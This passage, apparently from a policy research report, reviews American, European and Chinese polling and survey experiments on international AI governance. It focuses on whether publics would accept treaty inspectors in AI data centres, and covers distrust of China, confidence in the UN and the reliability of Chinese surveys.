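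The institute's question comes closest to testing support for international action against the China argument, because it included a warning that China might carry on without restrictions. Support of 55% after that warning is encouraging for advocates of a treaty. But the argument for action was about coordinating with allies, and the argument against described China as an adversary outside the agreement, so many respondents were probably picturing an agreement among friendly countries. Some of them might dislike a treaty that sends inspectors into both American and Chinese data centres, and the rest of the poll suggests why. By 71% to 17%, voters put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving its strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate. Democrats (77%) chose this about as often as Republicans (74%).

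### Would China keep its word?

America's New Majority Project found that 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI. Distrust was higher among Republicans (82%) than Democrats (66%), and only 4% of all respondents had a great deal of trust. The sponsor has a point of view. It sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", and it advises readers that the results show how the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. Asking about the Chinese Communist Party instead of China may also have increased distrust. The summary is undated, but it treats a 2022 White House document as the starting point for future laws, so the answers may be several years old.

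No pollster appears to have repeated the question since, but newer polls on China are consistent with the earlier result. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), an opt-in survey of 1,068 adult U.S. citizens in May 2026, found that 54% considered China unfriendly or an enemy and 22% considered it friendly or an ally. Democrats (54%) and Republicans (59%) hardly differed. In the same survey, 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies and 53% thought they should not. Far more (39%) favoured sharing medical research, so the objection is partly to sharing AI in particular.

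This is bad news for any inspection plan that might expose a company's methods to Chinese inspectors. But it is not a rejection of diplomacy, since 35% of respondents in the same survey wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% wanted a more distant one. That 35% must have included either some people who regard China as unfriendly or more than half of those who were unsure how to regard it.

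Fear of foreign AI is also widespread. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Someone with that fear could want America to build AI faster, or want to know what is happening inside Chinese data centres.

### How much confidence do Americans have in the UN?

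An inspectorate need not belong to the UN, but opponents would probably associate the two. In a February 2026 poll of 1,551 American adult citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 29% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the UN, 34% had some and 38% had very little.

Those numbers look poor until one sees how the other institutions in the same question did.

| Institution | A great deal or quite a lot | Some | Very little |
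|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| United Nations | 29% | 34% | 38% |
| US Supreme Court | 24% | 43% | 32% |
| CIA | 22% | 41% | 37% |

Slightly more respondents were confident in the UN than in the Supreme Court or the CIA, and about as many had very little confidence in the UN as in the CIA. The comparison with the CIA is useful because the main alternative to inspectors is for each country to watch the other with its own intelligence services. Americans who reject UN inspectors because they lack confidence in the UN may not trust the CIA's assurances much more.

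Low confidence in the UN also doesn't rule out support for a treaty that relies on it. In the 2025 survey on autonomous weapons, 74% backed a treaty with UN inspections. If confidence in the UN was the same among these respondents as in the Economist/YouGov poll, at least 12% of them had very little confidence in it and still backed the treaty. Some may have cared more about banning the weapons than about who did the inspecting, and others may have thought a mediocre inspector was better than none.

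### Two readings of distrust

The 74% could mean that an agreement is doomed. If China is going to cheat, America would be limiting itself for nothing, and letting inspectors into American data centres would add a risk of espionage. But distrust could also increase demand for inspectors. Nobody needs to inspect a partner who can be trusted, so the people most suspicious of China should insist most on inspection.

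Both can be true, because distrust lowers the value of the whole agreement while raising the value of inspection within it. Some invented scores make this clearer. Suppose an American voter values an agreement that China keeps at 10 points, and counts undetected Chinese cheating as a loss of 20. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, America withdraws and ends up where it started, at zero. Admitting inspectors costs 2 points in lost secrecy, whatever happens, and they catch 80% of cheating. For simplicity, without inspectors nobody catches any. If q is the voter's estimate of the chance that China cheats, the agreement is worth:

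- without inspectors, 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q
- with inspectors, 10(1 − q) − 20(0.2q) − 2 = 8 − 14q

| Voter's estimate that China cheats | Agreement without inspectors | Agreement with inspectors | What the voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 | An agreement without inspectors |
| 50% | −5 | 1 | An agreement only with inspectors |
| 80% | −14 | −3.2 | No agreement |

Trusting voters see little point in inspection, moderately suspicious voters insist on it, and very suspicious voters reject the agreement whatever it contains. With these scores, the agreement is worth signing until the chance of cheating reaches 57% if it includes inspectors, or 33% if it does not. A poll in which 74% "do not trust" China does not distinguish a voter who puts the chance of cheating at 50% from one who puts it at 80%, although they would vote differently on a treaty with inspectors.

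The result also depends heavily on confidence in the inspectors. If the voter thinks they would catch only 40% of cheating, the agreement with inspectors is worth 8 − 22q, and the limit falls from 57% to 36%, hardly better than with no inspectors. Suspicion of China can be an argument for inspection, but distrust of the UN would count against it by lowering confidence in the inspectors. An opponent of a treaty would therefore do well to attack the inspectors' competence as well as China's honesty.

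A split-sample survey could distinguish between the two readings. Pollsters would first ask everyone how likely China would be to keep an agreement limiting advanced AI, preferably a few weeks before the main survey, so that the question did not influence later answers. They would then ask a random half about a US–China treaty with limits but no inspectors, and the other half about the same treaty with inspectors in both countries' data centres. If people who distrust China supported the version with inspectors much more, their distrust would be raising demand for inspection. If they rejected both versions equally, it would be reducing support for the agreement itself. Pollsters could then find out whether these people doubted inspection or would reject a deal with China regardless by asking how often they thought inspectors would catch cheating.

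Without such a survey, the indirect evidence is mixed. RAND found that concern about Chinese leadership in AI did not make people more likely to choose a multinational partnership. This fits the pessimistic reading, though the question was about who should run AI. On the other hand, if 74% distrust China's compliance and 77% favour an inspection treaty, at least 51% must do both, assuming the two polls reached similar people. But the treaty question did not name China, and some of that 51% might change their minds if it did.

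Americans' attitude to AI companies is a domestic parallel. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent standards. At least 60% therefore held both views, so they did not think their distrust made standards pointless. But the US government can fine or close a company that refuses to comply, and it has no such power over China.

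## Do people in other countries want AI governed internationally?

In a December 2025 experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom slightly preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. This is a problem for an inspection treaty, because most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States and China. The experiment did not mention inspectors, so it measured support for international rules but not for having anyone enforce them.

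### Choosing between two proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each of the seven countries. In this conjoint experiment, each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied in three features:

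- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities, or technology firms regulating themselves.
- **Level:** national, or international.

Besides picking one proposal from each pair, respondents rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

The main results are marginal means, which measure how often people chose proposals with a particular feature, averaged over their other features. If nobody cared about a feature, its marginal mean would be 50%, since people always picked one of two proposals. International proposals scored just over 51% and national ones just under 49%, a gap of 2.9 percentage points. Safety scored about 56% and innovation about 44%, a gap of 12.5 points, more than four times as large.

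People's preferences are a little stronger than these gaps suggest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals were national or both were international, which pulls the marginal means towards 50% regardless of what people prefer. When one proposal was national and the other international, the international one must have won about 53% of the time. The same correction puts safety at about 61%.

The preference for international rules is weak, although chance is very unlikely to explain it with this many respondents. Making a proposal international also had little effect on its average rating, raising it by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. National proposals also averaged above the midpoint, so most people who preferred international rules were probably not rejecting national ones.

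The purpose of the rules mattered much more than who set them. The study's statistical model implies that people would choose a safety proposal written by technology firms at the national level about 53% of the time, and an innovation proposal written by governments at the international level about 47% of the time. Someone campaigning for a treaty would therefore do better to emphasize safety than international cooperation.

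The preference also grew during the survey. It was 2.8 points stronger in the last of the three topics a respondent saw than in the first (roughly 5 points versus 2). Topics appeared in random order, so this wasn't because warfare came last. Perhaps people warmed to international rules as they thought about them, or perhaps tired respondents chose an option that sounded more cooperative. Either way, the change suggests that the preference is not very settled.

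### The pattern by country

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people in each country chose a proposal. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | International over national | Margin of error | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | ±3.1 | 14.2 | −3.0 |
| India | 5.4 | ±2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
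| Brazil | 4.6 | ±1.6 | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | 4.2 | ±1.3 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | ±2.9 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 0.4 | ±1.3 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | ±1.3 | 1.3 | 10.5 |

The order of the top five means little, because most of the differences between them are within the margins of error. Those margins are wide in South Africa, India and the UK because few people with little education joined the panels there, so the pollster had to count some respondents as 16 or 17 people. Even the difference between the UK and the United States could be due to chance, but China clearly differs from all the others.

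Chinese and American respondents did support regulating AI. Asked whether AI requires regulation, the Chinese gave the highest average answer of the seven countries, at 5.6 out of 7, and Americans came third with 5.4. Indians gave the lowest, 4.8, yet favoured international rules. Support for regulating AI is evidently separate from support for regulating it internationally, so a poll that finds strong support for regulation in a country can't be used to predict that country's support for a treaty.

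Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy is systematically out of line with what citizens want. The evidence for this is strong on safety in most countries. It is much weaker on the choice between national and international rules, at least for the United States, where the government's preference for national rules does not contradict any clear public preference.

### Why would Americans and Chinese be less keen?

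The researchers suggest that people's preferences depend on their country's competitive position, as studies have found for trade and environmental policy. International rules would restrict the American and Chinese companies that lead the field. Brazil and South Africa have few such companies to protect, and international rules may be their only way to influence what OpenAI or DeepSeek does.

It is plausible that leading in AI makes people want national rules, but the explanation rests on China and the United States, where public opinion differs. If it were right, Americans should want national rules at least as much as the Chinese do, and they don't. Many Americans may not think they have a lead to protect, since Pew found in June 2026 that three times as many of them thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Britain, Germany and India also rank in the top ten on the AI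 index that the researchers used, yet their publics favoured international rules, so the explanation works only if ranking first or second affects opinion very differently from ranking fifth.

There are at least three other possibilities.

To an American, "rules agreed internationally by many countries" may mean rules that China helps to write, and to a Chinese respondent, rules that the United States helps to write. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) supports this interpretation with parallel surveys in which people in both countries trusted their own government most to govern AI and the other country's government least. Brazilians and Germans might dislike both superpowers without expecting either to use the rules against them.

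Chinese respondents may have preferred national rules partly because they have confidence in their own government. They favored government over company authority by 10.5 points, far more than respondents in any other country surveyed. Some may also have been reluctant to rank foreign rules above their government's in an online survey. Confidence in government can't explain the American result, because Americans were less keen on government authority than Germans or Britons were.

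**General attitudes to sovereignty.** Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Agreement was relatively high in Brazil and India, while American answers were more evenly spread. Americans may be less supportive of international rules in general, not just on AI.

These explanations matter because each calls for a different treaty. If people fear losing a lead, showing that the limits bind the rival country equally would help. If they distrust the rival, inspectors might reassure them. If they object to outside authority in general, inspectors would increase their opposition. The experiment did not vary which countries would take part, so it cannot separate the three explanations.

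### International rules for military AI

The preference for international governance was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg think this is because the effects of military AI obviously cross borders. By that reasoning, people might also favour international rules to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, which is the danger most proposals for inspecting data centres are meant to address. But none of the three topics covered that danger or the training of advanced models.

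The description of military AI probably helped. Respondents read about drones and missile systems that can operate "with limited or no human oversight", which is close to the use of military AI that people like least. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from advising commanders on non-lethal matters to killing without human involvement. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in all nine countries, including China and the United States, and people were considerably more accepting of the other uses.

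Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who see AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but found them more supportive. The researchers suspect that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. A public that fears AI could therefore demand either an arms treaty or more arms, so a poll showing widespread fear of AI is not enough to predict which of the two people would support.

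International rules for AI in warfare also lacked support in China and the United States, the countries a treaty would most need. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans again had no significant preference.

### Who prefers international rules?

International proposals had a sizeable advantage among people who agreed that their country should cooperate even if that means giving up some sovereignty, but almost none among people who disagreed.

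This second group did not lean clearly towards national rules, even though they had just rejected the idea of giving up sovereignty. It is more likely that nothing in the proposals provoked that objection than that the objection is weaker on AI than on other subjects. The word "international" appeared in one row of a table, with no mention of what a country would give up. A foreign inspector arriving at a data centre would be a much more vivid reminder.

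Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference. Left-right ideology made hardly any, but it was measured with questions about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for people. A voter who is moderate on all three but hostile to foreign institutions would count as a centrist.

This study defined elites as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. It compared the 1,632 respondents who met all three criteria with 6,446 who met none. The elites' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules. The elites were well-paid professionals, not legislators or diplomats, so the result provides little evidence about the views of the people who would negotiate a treaty.

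### How much did "international" ask of people?

Respondents read only that some proposals involve rules "set nationally by each country" and others rules "agreed internationally by many countries". They were not told whether an agency would supervise the rules, whether countries could be punished for breaking them, or whether outside inspectors would visit. Of the five proposals that polls tend to conflate, internationally agreed rules are the closest to a treaty, but the question left their contents unspecified.

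Each feature of the proposals varied separately, so technology firms wrote the rules in half of the international ones. Those proposals amounted to a worldwide industry code of conduct rather than an agreement between governments. Any increase in support for international rules when governments wrote them was too small to distinguish from zero.

An earlier experiment described international agreements in more detail. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Respondents again chose between pairs of proposals, but every proposal was international. The proposals varied in how many countries took part (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, the subject, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

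In preliminary results, people wanted as many countries as possible to join and wanted some form of enforcement. Across countries, they also preferred that the UN lead the drafting. The alternatives were the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together, so people may have preferred the UN because it is no country's rival. An American who has little confidence in the UN could still prefer it to China.

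The finding on enforcement is more relevant to inspection than anything in the 2025 experiment. Gallego and colleagues had thought that some populations might be reluctant to give up sovereignty. If respondents disliked outsiders checking on their country, they should have favored agreements with no enforcement, and overall they did not. But "enforcement" can mean fines or trade sanctions on other countries, so respondents could favor it without picturing inspectors in their own.

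Agreements on protecting personal data were the most popular in this experiment, although people named weapons and job losses as their biggest worries. This is consistent with the later finding on warfare, because that finding compared international with national rules on the same subject, while this experiment compared subjects within international agreements. The researchers had no firm explanation but suggested that people may think rules work better for data.

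### Europe and Britain

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. This does not show support for international oversight, because an authority independent of companies and ministers could still be entirely national. The interviews also date from spring 2024, before much of the recent alarm about AI. GovAI, a British research centre, reviews existing surveys in *What does the public think about AI* and finds general support for international governance, but only low to middling trust in governments and technology companies to manage AI well.

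*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. About a third (35%) of continental Europeans thought AI was already harming society, compared with half of Americans and 46% of Britons. The 2025 experiment did not let Germans say they were undecided between two proposals, so part of their 4-point preference for international rules may come from people with no preference.

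A briefing could influence undecided people the most, but the American survey that briefed voters on an inspection treaty has no obvious counterpart in Europe. Global deliberation projects could supply one. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposed adding public participation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to begin in July 2026, and warned of a public backlash without it. If such a project presented the case for and against inspectors to ordinary people in many countries, it would provide much of the evidence missing from the experiments.

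Polls in Britain show strong demand for control of advanced AI, mostly by British institutions. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence and 60% favoured prohibiting AI smarter than humans. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, contrasted the public's wish for far stricter rules with the British government's position.

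The same poll found 76% support for monitoring large computing clusters. Such monitoring would be central to verifying a treaty, so this is one of the few results from outside the United States about the work inspectors would do. However, the regulator proposed in the poll was the UK's own AI Safety Institute, and 74% supported giving it that role, so the result does not show support for foreign inspectors.

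British caution also weakens when a question mentions China. In an older survey by Public First, 43% of UK adults wanted Britain to put responsible development first even if countries like China took the lead, and 39% wanted it to stay at the technological frontier. Americans split almost the same way in the 2026 Politico poll. Britain has no comparable lead in AI, which is another reason to doubt that competitive position alone explains why Americans are less supportive of international rules.

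## What is known about opinion in China?

No pollster appears to have asked people in China whether foreign inspectors should be able to enter Chinese AI data centres. The closest evidence on international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, in which Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Other surveys, about the United States, nuclear weapons and the dangers of AI, suggest that the Chinese public distrusts the United States and worries less about AI than about American pressure, but still sees reasons to cooperate. Most of the respondents answered online, in a country where criticising the government can be risky.

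### More worried about America than about AI

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run a series of surveys on security since 2022. For *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), it questioned 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. They rated 17 possible threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), including these five:

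| Threat to China | Average rating | Rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th of the 17 concerns in the survey, below pandemics and climate change. More people worried about losing access to foreign technology, and that worry could hurt an inspection treaty because any plan that counts and caps AI chips will remind some Chinese people of American export controls. In the same survey, 79% believed the United States is trying to contain China's development, while 15% believed it hopes to cooperate for common prosperity. Chinese opponents of a treaty could call the inspectors another tool of containment, and many people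 would find that easy to believe.

Many people in China distrust the United States but still see common interests with it. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults that the Carter Center and Emory University ran between October 2025 and January 2026. 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, up from 61% in the summer. Yet 71% thought the two countries have common interests in global security, and 68% thought they have common interests in technological innovation. These figures imply that at least 44% both saw the United States as a threat and thought it shares China's interest in global security, which is roughly the attitude that arms control requires. The answer about innovation is more ambiguous, since it could just mean that respondents want the United States to sell chips to China.

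The terms of inspection would matter a good deal. Asked how China should respond when the United States restricts visas for Chinese students and workers, 40% of respondents in the same survey wanted China to restrict Americans in return, 32% wanted no change and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come. In the CISS survey, 85% supported retaliating against American tariffs, most commonly to safeguard national dignity. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* draws a similar conclusion about trade. None of these questions concerned inspection, but people who want to match American tariffs and visa rules would presumably object to inspectors in China unless China could send its own to the United States.

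Chinese respondents also seem to favor research cooperation more than admitting foreigners. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), more than 90% supported continuing international cooperation in scientific research, while 81% supported welcoming foreigners to study, work and do business in China, down from 86% in the previous survey. In 2025, deepening research cooperation was among the most popular ways to open China further, and relaxing the rules for foreigners coming to China was less popular. People could see an inspection treaty as either, depending on whether they hear supporters describe it as cooperation among scientists or opponents describe it as letting in foreigners.

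### What students thought about cooperation and a pause

The survey that came closest to asking about AI agreements covered only students. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two leading universities. About 61% disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 26% agreed and 14% were neutral or unsure.

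Corvino and Li take this to mean that students lean towards seeing cooperation as necessary for safe AI, which is probably right. But a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also disagree with the statement. Such pessimists were probably a minority, since only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race. Cooperation could also mean anything from joint research to inspection.

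When asked about an actual limit, a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI, 35% of the students were in favour and 43% were against. Corvino and Li compare this with American polls from 2023 that found between 51% and 61% in favour of a pause. In a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models.

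The same organisation found that 91% supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services, and 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. These respondents supported regulating AI much more than stopping it, so a treaty that required safety tests might be easier to defend in China than one that banned large training runs. But the students had their own government in mind as the regulator. The surveys also predate most of the public alarm about AI in 2026, so opinion may have changed.

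### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

Arms control offers a comparison because China has decades of experience with it. In 2021 Naomi Egel and Lincoln Hines published one of the few surveys of Chinese opinion on nuclear weapons, and found strong opposition to using them. *Under no circumstances?* (2024) challenges the usual interpretation of such findings. Its survey experiment in mainland China distinguished people's own preferences from what they would accept from their leaders, and found that many who personally disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons would still support their leaders' decision to use them.

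This distinction may be the most useful finding for predicting how the Chinese public would react to inspectors. If people would defer to their leaders on using a nuclear weapon, many would probably defer on admitting a team of foreign engineers. Polls showing public support for inspection, or opposition to it, would then be a weak guide to how people would react once Beijing had signed or refused. The comparison is imperfect because people may defer more readily in wartime, when criticising the leadership seems disloyal, than during a long negotiation.

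Neither nuclear finding concerns verification, and no published survey appears to have asked Chinese people about inspections under an arms treaty. The closest question is in CISS's 2024 survey, where 54% named preventing nuclear proliferation as an objective that China and the United States share. Only economy and trade ranked higher, at 56%. But nonproliferation is a light burden for China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises China as a nuclear weapon state, so it doesn't oblige China to accept the inspections required of countries without such weapons, whereas an AI treaty would subject China to inspection.

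### Who answers Chinese surveys

Restrictions on polling make it hard for anyone outside the state to survey Chinese citizens, according to Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, so foreign researchers cannot simply telephone a random sample of households. The Carter Center and Emory instead used a survey company in China with a large panel of respondents. CISS, a Chinese institution, has better access, but one of its stated aims is to explain China's policy positions to the world, which is a reason to be careful about its choice of questions.

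Both projects match their samples to the population on age, sex and region, and CISS also matches the urban-rural balance. Neither reports matching on education, and CISS's 2024 survey shows how much that can matter. Respondents said whether China should handle disagreements with other countries by relying mainly on its own strength, relying on the United Nations and international law, or cooperating with countries that support it.

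| Highest education | Share of sample | China's own strength | UN and international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school or less | 3% | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| High school | 12% | 43.2% | 31.4% |
| College or vocational degree | 76% | 41.5% | 33.6% |
| Master's or doctorate | 9% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| Everyone | 100% | 41.9% | 33.1% |

In this sample, 85% had been to college. Suppose instead that 60% had left education by the end of middle school, 20% had finished high school and 20% had a college degree, which is closer to China's adult population. With the same answers in each group, support for relying on China's own strength would be

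0.6 × 58.5 + 0.2 × 43.2 + 0.2 × 41.5 ≈ 52%

and support for relying on the UN and international law would fall to about 25%. A nine-point lead for self-reliance would become a lead of 27 points. The correction is rough, because only 82 people in the sample had so little schooling and their figure could be wrong by about 11 points either way. But the direction is clear enough, and it suggests that online surveys make China look friendlier to international institutions than it is.

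Another difficulty is that the questions are general. *Guns and Butter in China* (Xiao, Sadler and Quek, 2020) found that support for military spending in the abstract falls when people weigh it against domestic priorities. Support for "cooperation" on AI could shrink similarly if a question mentioned slower growth or foreigners reading a Chinese company's records.

### Hidden opinions and list experiments

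An article in China Leadership Monitor estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys, based on how many skip such questions or say they don't know. This method misses people who give a safe answer instead. Corvino and Li's respondents had particular reason to be careful, because they had to supply their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment. The researchers note that the answers favouring regulation and cooperation with the United States matched government policy, and that they could not easily control for respondents giving acceptable answers.

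A list experiment tries to get round this by asking people how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which ones. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I watch the news every day". The second group reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government's policy on AI".

Suppose people in the first group agree with 1.7 statements on average and those in the second with 2.3. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the extra statement must account for the difference. The estimated share who agree with it is 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6, or 60%. If 90% of a comparable sample say yes when asked directly, direct questioning has overstated support by about 30 percentage points.

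This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate of 60% might have a margin of error of eight points, whereas the direct figure of 90% from 1,000 people would have a margin of about two. The method can also fail, because someone who agrees with all four statements reveals their view on each one, and people reading a longer list may undercount the statements they agree with.

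List experiments in China have found much less support for the regime than direct questions have. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) used four list experiments to estimate that direct questions overstated support by about 25 percentage points. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024), more than 90% of respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

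Subtracting 25 points from every Chinese poll would be a mistake, because these experiments measured support for the regime, which is a more dangerous subject than AI safety. On policy questions, CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes survey data in which citizens hold diverse views and do not always support the government's choices. The direction of any bias in polls on AI inspection would depend on Beijing. Polls would probably exaggerate public support for a treaty if the leadership backed it, and opposition if the leadership denounced inspectors. Beijing has not yet taken a clear position on foreign inspectors, so this would be a good time to ask, while people have less to fear from an honest answer.

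### What Chinese experts want

There is even less systematic evidence about experts. The Center for Long-Term AI surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields and found that 76% thought AI at or above human level was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. People with that timeline would have seen little urgency in inspecting data centres, though progress since then has probably changed many minds. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a study in which Chinese scholars preferred binding regulation to weak ethical guidelines. Binding rules are easier to inspect than guidelines, but the review does not connect this preference to foreign inspectors.

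The rest of the evidence is statements by individual experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty limiting training runs, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng Yi, who leads the Center for Long-Term AI, said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. Xue Lan complained that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xiao Qian of CISS called for trust and cooperation with the United States to address existential risks. MIRI wants a treaty and chose which statements to include, so the collection shows that some prominent Chinese experts take the danger seriously, but not that most do.

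Some have gone further and endorsed verification. In September 2024, Xue, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western scientists in Venice in signing a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The statement called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by AI developers and other states. Verification can also rely on chips and software, so the signatories did not commit to on-site inspection. But their support shows that the idea of outsiders checking Chinese claims is not taboo among senior Chinese scientists.

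Such experts could argue at home that inspection would also protect China from American cheating. The United States has more of the most advanced chips, and an American promise to limit training runs would be worth little to Beijing if it could not be checked. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) makes the less ambitious argument that the two countries share a responsibility to avoid systemic or existential risk, though Xiao doubts that they can easily become partners in AI.

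The case against inspection draws on Chinese thinking about arms control. China has traditionally preferred declarations of intent and rules of behaviour, while American negotiators have emphasised numerical limits and detailed verification. Chinese strategists have defended nuclear secrecy by arguing that a small arsenal is safer when an enemy cannot find it. A country with fewer advanced chips could reason similarly about data centres, because inspections would reveal how far behind it is and which workarounds it has found. This argument would be weaker if China caught up, and it applies less to monitoring that reveals only whether a training run exceeds an agreed limit.

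### How opinion could reach China's leaders

Beijing's official position is that countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible, as Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025. China's leaders do not need to win an election to sign a treaty, and the legislature that approves treaties is unlikely to defy them. Public opinion can still affect what they do. According to the Bangkok Post, academics who ran a survey on Taiwan argue that even unelected leaders have reasons to keep policy in line with popular views.

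Nationalism is the most obvious source of pressure. Weiss, a political scientist, analysed five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found more hawkish than dovish attitudes, especially among internet users and elites. This is in some tension with CISS's finding that educated people are keener on the UN, though a person can want both a stronger army and a role for international law. Angry posts about foreigners in a Chinese data centre could make inspection politically damaging for the officials who agreed to it.

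Leaders can also exaggerate that pressure to get better terms. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion. American negotiators should therefore be sceptical if they are told that the Chinese people would never accept inspectors. No survey supports the claim, and the party could do much to change public opinion if it wanted an agreement.

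An experiment in CISS's 2025 survey gives some idea of how easily news coverage changes opinion. One group rated the United States 41 out of 100 without reading anything first. Groups that first read positive or neutral news reports gave it 48 and 50, and a group that read negative reports gave it 35. Months of coordinated coverage could presumably change ratings more than one set of articles did, though the effect of one reading may fade quickly. The reports were about trade, and views on sovereignty may be harder to change.

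Experts may influence Chinese policy more directly than the public does. *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control*, a study from the 1990s, credits discussions between Chinese and American specialists with influencing China's decision to join the NPT. Specialists from the two countries now discuss AI as well. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a joint project on AI and security since October 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) appeared a month after the two countries' leaders agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, though the timing does not prove that the experts caused the dialogue. If Beijing ever considers admitting inspectors, it will probably consult people like Xue and Xiao before it takes public opinion into account, but nobody has systematically asked such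 people what access they would accept.

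## Do experts, officials and company leaders agree with the public?

Many experts, governments and company leaders outside China support some international oversight of AI, as most Americans do in polls, but the US government opposes it. No survey of elites or the public appears to have asked whether foreign inspectors should enter data centres in the respondent's own country. Elite surveys are also hard to compare with public polls, because researchers have mostly asked experts whether oversight would work or will ever happen, while pollsters asked the public whether they would favour it.

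### What experts expect

The most recent large survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank whose members are foreign policy professionals and companies. Brandt and Segal report its 362 responses, collected from April to June 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. CFR emailed the survey to its members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older, so the results lean toward the views of older North Americans.

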